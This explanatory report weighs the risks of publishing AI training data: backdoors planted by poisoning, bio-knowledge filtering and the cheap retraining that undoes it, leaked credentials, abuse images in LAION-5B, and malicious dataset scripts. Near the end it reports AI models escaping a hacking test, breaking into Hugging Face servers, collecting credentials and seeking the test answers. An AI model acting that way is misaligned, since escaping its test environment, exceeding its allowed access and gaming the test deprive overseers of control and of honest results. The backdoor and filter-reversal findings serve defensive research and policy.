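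Small post-training sets are the greater concern because they are used late in training, so less clean training follows to weaken a backdoor. The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues also suggest that mixing in more clean examples doesn't help much.

Filtering may not help either. A model can pick up another model's traits from text that seems unrelated to them, and Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used this effect to poison a harmless-looking dataset. The poison survived all 11 defences they tried on the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. It could also plant behaviour that appeared only when a user entered a password. They report that defenders could not filter out the poison even if they knew exactly how the attacker had placed it, and recommend examining the trained model as well.

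Hashes offer no protection in this case, because they verify only that a file is the one its publisher released. If the publisher is dishonest, or had already included data that someone else poisoned, every downloader's copy will pass the check. Withholding data would stop a developer from passing poisoned data on to others this way, but it wouldn't protect that developer from poisoned data in the datasets it downloads.

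## Can training data itself help someone build a weapon?

Someone who wants to build a weapon could read the technical material in a training dataset, or train a model on that material and ask the model for help. Most research on this danger concerns biology, where the same knowledge can often be used for both medicine and weapons.

The risk added by publishing training data depends mainly on how hard the material is to get elsewhere. This difficulty varies widely between ordinary web text, text a developer has flagged as hazardous, laboratory measurements on viruses, and test questions about dangerous subjects.

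### Web text that anyone could find

A large web corpus is likely to include some hazardous science, along with a much larger amount of ordinary biology. Publishing another adds little risk, because search engines lead to most of the same pages and several large corpora are already free to download.

The weights of a model trained on the corpus would help a weapon builder more than the corpus itself. A model can explain a difficult paper and answer follow-up questions, while someone searching the corpus has to know what to look for and finds only passages of text. For this kind of text, the usual view that data is safer to release than weights is sound.

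### Filtering out hazardous text

Developers can remove hazardous text before training so that the model never learns from it. This is attractive for open-weight models because users can cheaply train away a model's refusals, but doing so doesn't give the model knowledge it never acquired.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, mainly from EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They targeted "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. According to EleutherAI's blog post about the project, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, this choice let the team be fairly open about its data and results.

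The filter had two steps. Software first looked for about 6,000 terms typical of the target topics, and passed any document with at least two of them to a small language model. That model, which the team had trained on labelled examples, decided whether to reject the document. A stricter version skipped the second step and rejected everything the word list caught. It removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36 percent in the final, more selective stage. Using the second step cut the final-stage figure to 4.96 percent. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

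#### What the models lost

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions. The unfiltered model scored about 50 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. But they found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, so they also made two stricter versions of the test.

In one version of the test, the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The other version kept the multiple-choice format. On that version, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model but above models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts how a model internally processes hazardous text. Filtering caused no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities.

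O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 24,453 documents about the target topics. They report that the filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 weight updates and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected only after pretraining. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not weaken the effect of filtering.

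Undoing the filter this way takes ten thousand updates, many more than undoing other safeguards, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing would cost less than $100. That assumes the attacker already has suitable text to train on.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at this, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. How much this matters is debatable, since anyone who has the right passage can also read it without a model.

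#### What the rejected text is worth

O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code. They held back the documents the filter had removed, "in an abundance of caution", although these were about harmless proxy topics.

Filtering concentrates hazardous material in the rejected pile, so a precise filter leaves a more dangerous pile than a crude one. The stricter filter rejected about one document in 12. Even if it caught all the hazardous material, that material would be only about 12 times as concentrated in the rejected pile as in the original corpus, and most of the pile would still be ordinary biology. A hypothetical filter that caught everything hazardous while rejecting just 0.01 percent of documents would leave a pile in which the material was 10,000 times as concentrated. Publishing that pile would spare a weapon-maker much of the searching and give them data to train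 a model on.

The developer of a fully open model can publish its training data without revealing the text that was filtered out, because the model never trained on that text. But if the developer also publishes the unfiltered pool, anyone can compare the two datasets to find what was removed.

Withholding the text a filter rejected protects less if the original pool is already public, because others can build a filter to collect the hazardous text. The team's filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. That would cost about $7,900 at the October 2026 deal price of $2.74 per processor-hour, or $11,500 at the $4 that Maiwald and colleagues assume. Building a good filter also takes labelled examples and expert judgement, which may be harder to get than the processors.

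#### Mixed results elsewhere

Other teams have found both larger and smaller effects. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. The team calls this a 33 percent reduction because it counts only accuracy above the 25 percent expected from guessing: (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33. The model had little of this knowledge to lose, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models. One of the filters, which added a second check by a much larger model, slightly raised accuracy on the hazardous questions.

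Filtering training data may work better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. When they removed whole documents, the largest model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing. When they removed individual words and phrases, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing.

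Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, also found that the gap widened as models grew, up to 5 billion weights. As an alternative to filtering, they propose training the model to store hazardous knowledge in separate modules, which the developer can delete before release. The developer could still give trusted users a version with the modules intact.

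The clearest case of data filtering falling short is OpenAI's gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI reused an existing filter for weapons-related text and roughly halved the text taken from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Halving the text on a topic is much milder than removing it, so this result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*.

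Casper and colleagues conclude from such results that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field. It works less well for narrow topics, or for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model can learn to be rude from almost any text, while a precise scientific fact appears in only a few documents.

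Outsiders can rarely check what companies remove from their training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, calling AI companies "incredibly secretive" about what they remove. Companies also filter differently. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filtering out sexual content and personal information, but leaves filters tailored to specific harms for future work.

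### Models trained without viruses

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of human language. A genome model predicts the letters of DNA much as a language model predicts words, and a protein model does the same for the building blocks of proteins. Scientists use these models to predict what a mutation will do or to design new sequences.

Developers of biological AI models have relied on filtering training data to make the models safe to release. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, trained its open genome model, Evo 2, on 9 trillion letters of DNA but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed viral sequences and those linked to an official list of dangerous agents and toxins.

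Three teams have tested whether further training on public data brings the missing ability back.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) retrained the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. Its median perplexity (lower is better) on 12 viruses it hadn't been trained on fell from 3.83 to 3.55. A control version retrained on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73, and the difference between the two retrained versions was not statistically significant.

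The retrained model also gained some ability to predict how mutations change the behaviour of an unseen virus. It scored 0.59 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. An existing specialist tool scored 0.8, so anyone who wanted such predictions already had a better option.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) trained the same version of Evo 2 on some species of virus. It learned to predict a close relative of those species within an hour on one processor, but learned much less about more distant relatives, even with far more training. In a separate test, it predicted the effects of mutations. The average correlation between its predictions and laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after about 29 processor-hours, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation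 Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson say that a correlation of around 0.2 is far too low for reliable misuse.

Wei and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the effects of mutations from the internal activity of the unmodified Evo 2. The program did about as well as the same method did with an unfiltered protein model. But it had to learn from laboratory measurements, so this approach also depends on someone having published them.

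Black and Wei could not compare Evo 2 with an identical model trained on unfiltered data, because none exists. Maiwald and colleagues made that kind of comparison by training their own protein models from scratch, with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation between the unfiltered model's predictions and laboratory measurements on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by only 0.071. On other proteins, both versions improved by about 0.23. Filtering therefore limited performance on viral proteins, more strongly in larger models, with almost no loss on other proteins.

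Further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, the computing cost $47 to $79. The formula for training compute puts this at no more than about 0.4 percent of the computation in the original run. Doing the same for a model roughly a fifth the size cost about $15, so the cost rises with size and could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

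Because all the sequences came from public sources, Maiwald and colleagues did not include the cost of finding them in their estimate. They warn that other kinds of data may be harder to get. They did not release their models, the removed data or the code for restoring the ability.

### Open weights and missing data

Undoing a filter costs an attacker roughly the price of getting the missing data plus the price of training on it. Training cost under $100 in the experiments, but the data can cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues report that making the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000, and suggest that collecting good material for an attack might take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help.

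This means that the risk of publishing a filtered model's weights depends on whether anyone publishes the missing data, and the reverse.

| | The missing data is hard to get | The missing data is public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered weights are public | An attacker must gather the data, perhaps for tens of thousands of dollars, then train the model | An attacker only has to train the model, for under $100 in the experiments so far |
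| Weights are private | An attacker has neither, and the developer can watch for misuse | An attacker can train someone else's open-weight model on the data |

It makes no difference who publishes the data. A university that posts a new dataset can weaken the protection that data filtering gave to every open-weight model trained without that data, including models released years earlier. Assessing the marginal risk of each release separately would miss this, because the dataset and the model could each look harmless until the other exists.

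Filtering one model also achieves little if an equally capable unfiltered model is free to download. Attackers would simply use that one.

When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of virus from the training data, the model lost ability mostly on those families. It apparently needed data on a family to predict that family well. This offers some hope to supporters of open models, because developers could release filtered weights with less worry if society could control a small amount of crucial data. But the results on close relatives suggest that withholding data on a single virus would accomplish little if similar viruses were already in public databases.

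Controlled data can also leak through a model trained on it. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) studies how an outsider might recover training sequences from Evo 2 by giving it short stretches of DNA and reading the sequence it generates next. The tests used DNA from bacteria and the viruses that infect them. If the method works on more sensitive data, publishing a model's weights could also expose part of its dataset.

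### Measurements that link sequence to function

A virus's genome is a string of letters that doesn't by itself show how the virus behaves. Biologists find that out in the laboratory, for instance by changing a protein in many small ways and measuring the effect of each change. These functional measurements are scarce, and they are slow and expensive to make. The benchmark that Maiwald and colleagues used for their largest model had 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins.

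Publishing new measurements of this kind could add more risk than publishing almost any other training data, because an attacker has no easy substitute for them. It could even add more risk than releasing the weights of a filtered model, since people can use the data to train many models, including better future ones.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling access to such data before anyone publishes it. The proposal sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from the data. Maiwald and Black helped write it, so the experiments and the policy come partly from the same people.

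| Level | What a model could learn | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Everyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Users whose activity the provider logs and limits |
| 2 | Hazardous traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users who have proved their identity |
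| 3 | Hazardous traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Users with approval for a particular project |
| 4 | What makes a variant of a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than known natural forms | Users who have passed advance screening |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. The operator could refuse to release the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. Health researchers already use similar systems for medical records, though not for large-scale AI training.

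Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. The rules would cover both private and government-funded laboratories, and scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them. More than 100 researchers connected with a 2025 biotechnology conference had already endorsed the general idea of controlling data to prevent harmful uses of AI. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with one of the proposal's writers, includes an estimate that the controls would affect about 1 percent of biological data.

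*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a similar plan from NTI, an American security nonprofit, to set levels of access to biological AI tools according to their risk. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, also proposes managed access to American biological data, partly to make the data more useful, because it now sits in separate collections that don't work together.

#### Objections from open science

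Scientists have strong reasons to share data quickly, especially in an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, praises the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues but asks how it would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but this would help only after officials recognise the outbreak. Vaccine researchers may also need earlier data on related viruses, and would do better if they had already worked with it for years.

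Access committees can also be slow and arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that committees controlling human genetic data in the United States sometimes take months, and that scientists can rarely appeal. The deadlines and appeals they propose are meant to prevent this, but would need staff and money. Small laboratories would depend on a secure computing service that nobody has built yet.

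The proposal covers only newly created data, which is realistic because nobody can recall what is already public. The controls would therefore not have prevented any of the restorations that Black, Wei and Maiwald demonstrated. They would matter most for future measurements of a kind that public databases lack. They would also fail if other countries published the same data freely, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues call for international agreement.

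Even the ranking of levels is uncertain, because it depends on the assumption that functional measurements are especially important for dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If larger models can infer function from sequences, which are plentiful, then guarding the measurements will protect much less.

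### Questions that test dangerous knowledge

Publishing test questions helps developers find out whether a model contains hazardous knowledge and gives researchers a shared way to compare methods. A human reader learns very little from a set of multiple-choice questions, particularly when the set is limited to harmless proxies for that knowledge, as WMDP is.

The questions can nevertheless serve as training data. To see how capable an attacker could make gpt-oss in biology, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions and several other public test sets. They also used private data and web-browsing exercises, so their results don't show how much the public questions contributed.

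The same material is useful for defence. Chen and colleagues used WMDP questions to generate examples for testing their filters. O'Brien and colleagues drew their list of warning terms from the papers that accompany WMDP, then used the same papers to attack the filtered models. WMDP's makers publish the questions but ask people to register before downloading the papers. This modest form of graded access is sensible because the papers make far better training material than the questions. A set of detailed, correct answers about real weapons would warrant much stricter control.

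The questions and papers are of little use for training without a capable model. The risk from publishing them therefore grows as open-weight models improve.

### Data or laboratory skill?

There is good evidence that data limits what specialised biological models can do. When Maiwald and colleagues removed training data and changed nothing else, the targeted ability fell, and it rose again when they put the data back. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) summarises a US National Academies report that describes data as the leading indicator of what such models will be able to do. The report also finds that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures.

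This does not establish that a lack of data is what stops people from building weapons. Maiwald and colleagues say their tests measure a model's ability on viral proteins, not its ability to cause harm, and that no benchmark yet connects the two for this kind of model. Someone with a perfect prediction would still have to make the weapon and get it to work.

OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss offer some evidence that practical skill is harder to teach a model than written knowledge. Wallace and colleagues retrained the model as an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars might. The retrained model answered written questions about biology very well and beat human experts on one test. It remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after the team built a dataset to teach it that skill. The researchers add that a novice probably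 couldn't have assembled some of the data. The tests date from August 2025, and newer open-weight models may have closed some of the gap.

Laboratory work also limits legitimate scientists who have both the data and the model. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that making long DNA molecules and putting them into living cells is still expensive and slow, which restricts how many AI designs researchers can test. But Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, describes working viruses that researchers designed using an AI model further trained on relevant data. The viruses infect only bacteria, and the team that made them had expert biologists and a well-equipped laboratory as well as the right dataset.

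## What if a published dataset contains live passwords, illegal images or malicious code?

A working password, a link to an illegal image or a program that attacks the computer it runs on can do harm as soon as someone uses or opens it. Data on biological viruses becomes dangerous only after someone uses it to train a model or do laboratory work. Publishing a dataset exposes any immediately harmful items that were private. It also spreads those that were already on the web, though this may lead someone to find and deal with them.

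### Working credentials

Programs use credentials such as passwords and API keys to access online services. An API key is a long string of characters tied to a customer's account. Programmers should keep credentials on a private server, but some paste them into web pages, where anyone who views the page's code can read them. Software that collects web text for training copies these credentials too.

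*Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a search for working credentials in Common Crawl, a public web archive. Leon's employer, Truffle Security, searched the 2.67 billion pages of the December 2024 crawl with its program TruffleHog, which finds strings that look like credentials and tries each one on the service it belongs to. The team counted only credentials that a service accepted, and found 11,908 of them on 2.76 million pages. Nearly 1,500 were keys for Mailchimp, an email marketing service, which criminals could use to send fraudulent messages in a company's name.

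Despite the title, the team searched Common Crawl, not DeepSeek's own dataset, which is private. Developers discard most of Common Crawl before training, so the count doesn't show how many keys any particular model was trained on.

All of the keys were already on public web pages when Common Crawl copied them, but the archive made them easier to collect. The team needed only 20 servers to search pages from 47.5 million hosts, and TruffleHog is open-source, so a criminal could do the same. In a podcast, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security threats, compared the archive to a search engine but pointed out that the archive also holds many years of old pages.

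#### Why a copied key is harder to withdraw

If a key appears on only one web page, its owner can delete it and hope that nobody has noticed. Once an archive has copied the page and other people have built datasets from the archive, deleting the original leaves those copies in place. The owner then has to revoke the key, which means getting the service to stop accepting it, so that every copy stops working at once.

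But the owner has to know about the leak, and replacing the key can be a lot of work. In Leon's search, 63 percent of the keys appeared on more than one page, and a single key for the service WalkScore turned up on 1,871 subdomains. Revoking such a key could break part of every site that uses it. The team decided it couldn't explain the problem to some 12,000 website owners, most of whom wouldn't know how their sites had been built. Instead, it contacted the companies whose customers were most affected, and they revoked or replaced several thousand keys.

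A key can also become dangerous after publication. Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that Google told developers for over a decade that the keys for services such as Google Maps were not secret. Then Gemini, Google's AI service, began accepting the same keys, so strangers who found one could access its owner's uploaded files and run up charges. Truffle Security found 2,863 such keys in the November 2025 crawl, according to PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI*. A publisher who had checked those pages a few years earlier would have had no reason to remove the keys.

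#### Credentials in published datasets

In 2026 the same company searched every public dataset on Hugging Face. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets, or about 29 per terabyte, almost the same as the 30 per terabyte in Common Crawl. One credential gave access to personal information covering an estimated 3.7 percent of the world's population, so the total is a poor measure of the damage a thief could do.

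It is also weak evidence of how much risk publication adds. Many of these datasets contain web text, so their keys may already have been public, unlike a key in files that someone uploaded from a company's internal systems.

Hugging Face runs TruffleHog on uploaded files and advises users to run it too. Ayrey's result shows that these measures have not been enough. Truffle Security benefits from publicity about leaked keys, but its method for showing that the keys work is hard to fault, because it tests them by logging in.

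For credentials, a carelessly published dataset is riskier than the weights of a model trained on it, because the weights are much less useful to an attacker looking for them. The model may have memorised a key that appeared thousands of times in the data, but it is unlikely to reproduce one that appeared only once. Models also generate strings that only look like keys, so the attacker would have to test them all to find any real ones.

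### Illegal images and LAION-5B

The German nonprofit LAION compiled LAION-5B in 2022. LAION (2023) emphasised that the dataset is an index, with links to about 5.85 billion images but no copies of them. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on part of this index.

Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) gives the count as 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008.

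American law forbids most researchers to view such images, so the team had to identify them without looking. In an interview with Thiel, Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, drew out how they did it:

1. The team began with images that LAION's own software had rated as probably sexual. It sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that computes a fingerprint of an image and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images.
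2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such material, checked the matches and weeded out mistakes.
3. The team used the confirmed matches to choose more images for PhotoDNA to check. For images that PhotoDNA didn't recognise, it used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, and sent the likeliest cases to the Canadian centre.
4. The team also compared the hashes stored in the index with a list of known images from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation that receives reports of abuse.

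In early 2023, LAION had computed the hashes used in the last step because Carlini and colleagues had shown that attackers could poison a dataset by swapping the images its index links to.

The true number was probably higher, because about 30 percent of the addresses the team checked no longer worked. Thiel guessed that the dataset had held two to five times as many abuse images as the team found.

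#### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and urged users to delete or clean their copies. It couldn't simply remove the illegal links and publish the rest, because anyone who compared the two versions would have had a list of links to abuse images.

The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024. According to LAION (2024), the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, supplied 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and their addresses. LAION used these and a list from Thiel to find and remove 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported. It also removed tens of millions of other entries so that people could not identify the illegal ones by comparing the two versions. Users must give their affiliation and agree to conditions before downloading the new version.

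LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead by then. That limit is reasonable for images the child-protection organisations already knew about, but hash matching can't find images that nobody has catalogued.

#### What publication changed

LAION's index helped spread abuse images that were already online, some of them on mainstream social media. It could lead people to the images, and developers who downloaded the indexed pictures for training also stored illegal ones, usually without knowing it.

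Thiel told Hendrix that the team could analyse the training data only because it was open, and that he suspected closed image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers reported the addresses they found to the American and Canadian centres so that the source images could be taken offline.

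Publishing a dataset doesn't mean that anyone will inspect it soon or well. A user reported a suspicious LAION-5B entry to Hugging Face in August 2022, and 404 Media found that seven months passed before anyone dealt with it. Most people can't legally search for abuse images, so Stanford's investigation depended on fingerprint databases and on organisations permitted to check the results. LAION objects to how Stanford announced the findings. It says that it heard about them from a journalist one day before the report came out, that the researchers had known for weeks or months, and that it could have acted sooner.

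Another dataset, NudeNet, went unexamined for much longer. It is a collection of more than 700,000 pictures for training software to detect nudity. *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* (Maiberg, 2025) reports that the Canadian centre found abuse images in it. People had been able to download NudeNet since June 2019, and more than 250 academic works had used or cited it. Because it contains the pictures themselves rather than an index of links, people can still get a picture from the dataset after it is taken off the web.

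Developers can prevent much of this harm without keeping their data secret. Thiel said that LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image while compiling the index if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection now recommends that distributors have their datasets checked by such organisations and give users a way to report illegal content.

#### Image models compared with the index

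Thiel considered the models a bigger problem than the data. Stable Diffusion 1.5 can generate new abuse images, including ones that show real children, even though its weights do not contain a library of pictures. Thiel told Hendrix of at least five recent cases in which people appeared to have used models derived from Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of schoolchildren. Such a model can combine what it learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children, so removing the illegal images from its training data would not be enough to prevent this. According to the Stanford report, the presence of illegal images in the data probably still influences what the model produces.

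The report recommended that people stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. Runway, which had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, eventually removed it from Hugging Face, as PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports. By then there were probably thousands of models based on it. Authorities can make an index's links useless by taking down the images, but a downloaded model can keep producing new images. For this harm, weights do seem more dangerous than data, as is usually assumed, though the published index had made the model easier to train.

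### Malicious code in dataset files

Plain text can't harm the computer that stores it, but a dataset on a sharing platform may come with a loading script, a small program that downloads the files and converts them into a usable form. Loading the dataset runs this script, which can do anything the user's other programs can do, including stealing passwords.

The most recent count that covers datasets appears to be in *Models Are Codes* (2024), which searched Hugging Face for harmful code. It found malicious loading scripts in 9 of about 176,000 datasets (roughly one in 20,000) and 91 malicious models among about 705,000 (roughly one in 7,700). Some of the code stole credentials, and some gave an outsider control of the machine that ran it.

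Hugging Face gradually stopped supporting these scripts. It turned off its online preview for datasets with scripts because people were abusing the feature, according to a staff reply in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*. Its library for loading datasets then stopped running scripts by default, and dropped support for them in 2025. Publishers now have to use formats that hold only data.

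Hugging Face's own servers remained vulnerable. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an intruder used a malicious dataset in July to run code on a machine that processes uploads. The intruder collected credentials and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

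Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face and kept exploring* that the intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and were trying to get the answers. The only customer content they reached was a set of solutions to the test, stored in five datasets.

In cases like these, publication does create the harm, but the publisher is an attacker using the dataset to deliver it. Attackers could still upload malicious files even if honest developers withheld their training data. An honest developer who releases plain text or tables adds almost no risk of this kind, although one who republishes someone else's package could pass on whatever is hidden in it.

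Model files can also contain malicious code, and the recent evidence is more extensive for them than for datasets. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) examined five platforms and found around 45,000 repositories that run code when a user loads the model. The code is not necessarily malicious, but users have to trust whoever wrote it. The study concludes that Hugging Face's automatic scans are insufficient on their own and that the other platforms have weaker protection.

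Attackers also exploit the popularity of particular models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* describes a copy of an OpenAI release whose scripts installed password-stealing software. The copy showed 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated the number. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that a security firm scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five models that used another technique. Together they had 2,428 downloads. All five were advertised as "uncensored", so the likely victims were people looking for models without safeguards.

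Storing weights in formats that hold only numbers makes them safer to load, as storing data in plain tables does, but the software that reads the files can still have flaws. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* reports a flaw that let a model's configuration file run code even when the user had switched on the recommended protection. People downloaded the affected versions an estimated 232 million times in six months, though the flaw worked only if they had installed a certain add-on.

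## Does publishing data make models safer to trust?

Publishing training data lets outsiders look for problems that the developer missed or hid, which could outweigh some of the risks. Computer-security researchers have long debated a similar trade-off for software, and most now favour openness. But predicting a model's behaviour from its training data is much harder than predicting a program's behaviour from its code.

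### The case from computer security

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military code should stay secure even if the enemy steals its entire design. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "The enemy knows the system being used". Under Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key has to stay secret. This is a short piece of information, such as a password, that users can replace if it leaks.

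Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply this tradition to AI. They accept that hiding a design can slow attackers, who must first work out how the system functions. The fallacy is relying on secrecy as the main defence. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, and secrecy keeps out people who might have reported it.

Security researchers use the phrase "many eyes" for the benefit of outside review, the idea that if enough people examine a system, someone will spot each flaw. NIST chooses encryption methods through public competitions in which entrants must publish their full designs so that anyone can try to break them. Many software companies pay strangers who report flaws. Researchers usually tell the developer privately and publish after the developer has had time to fix the flaw. Outside review has worked for datasets too, as when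 researchers found abuse images through LAION-5B's published index.

Hall and colleagues see training data as a new difficulty. The developer of an email program can publish its code without publishing anyone's email. A model's behaviour comes from its data, so outsiders learn little from the code alone. But the data may include material that the developer has a legal or ethical duty to keep private. Substitutes such as synthetic data carry their own risks, and Hall and colleagues leave the problem open.

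Kerckhoffs's principle implies that developers shouldn't rely on a secret dataset to protect a model, for instance by hiding gaps in its safety training. But it doesn't require them to publish everything, because a dataset resembles both a design and a key. It determines what the system does, as a design would, but it may have to stay secret, as a key would. If it leaks, the developer can't replace it without training a new model.

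#### An argument over the definition of open source

In 2024 the Open Source Initiative was drafting its definition of open-source AI, which lets developers withhold training data if they describe it. A post on its forum, *Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1*, argued that users couldn't assess the vulnerabilities of models whose data was withheld. It considered 11 candidates for a top-ten list of security risks from OWASP, a software-security organisation, and concluded that withholding data would enable or worsen all of them.

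The argument that publishing data makes models safer to trust is strongest for backdoors and poisoned data, since the evidence may be in the files. It is weak for several other risks. For example, an attacker might trick a customer-service model into deleting a company's database. The company can prevent this by limiting which commands the database accepts from the model, without knowing anything about the training data.

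The post argues more convincingly that businesses can use models from Meta or Mistral, a French AI company, with some confidence because those companies have reputations to protect and many users who would notice problems. An unknown developer has neither, so its users have more need to inspect the training data.

Another participant imagined a model that adds an advertisement to every answer. If a conventional open-source program did this, a user could delete the code responsible and rebuild the program. The participant thought users of a model could do nothing without its data. However, they could try to remove the advertisements by fine-tuning, which doesn't need the original data. With the data, they could also retrain the model, but they would have to pay for a new training run.

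### Four differences from software

Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caution that open code is safer only if people study it and developers promptly fix the flaws they find. Zingg and colleagues identify four differences between language models and software that give reason to doubt that either condition holds for the models.

**Training is hard to reproduce.** Anyone can rebuild many open-source programs from their code and compare the result with the distributed version, bit by bit. Retraining a model, however, is expensive and almost certainly produces different weights.

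**Models are hard to patch.** Most software fixes change a few lines of code and reach users through automatic updates. Fine-tuning a model to remove a flaw is unreliable and sometimes only hides the flaw better. Retraining from scratch is expensive, and even a retrained model can produce harmful text that was never in its data. Developers also have no established way to send a fix to people who run their own copies, and a fix may not work on copies those people have modified.

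Vulnerabilities in a model harm third parties. Someone who wants the model's help with a weapon won't install a fix, and other users installing it doesn't protect anyone.

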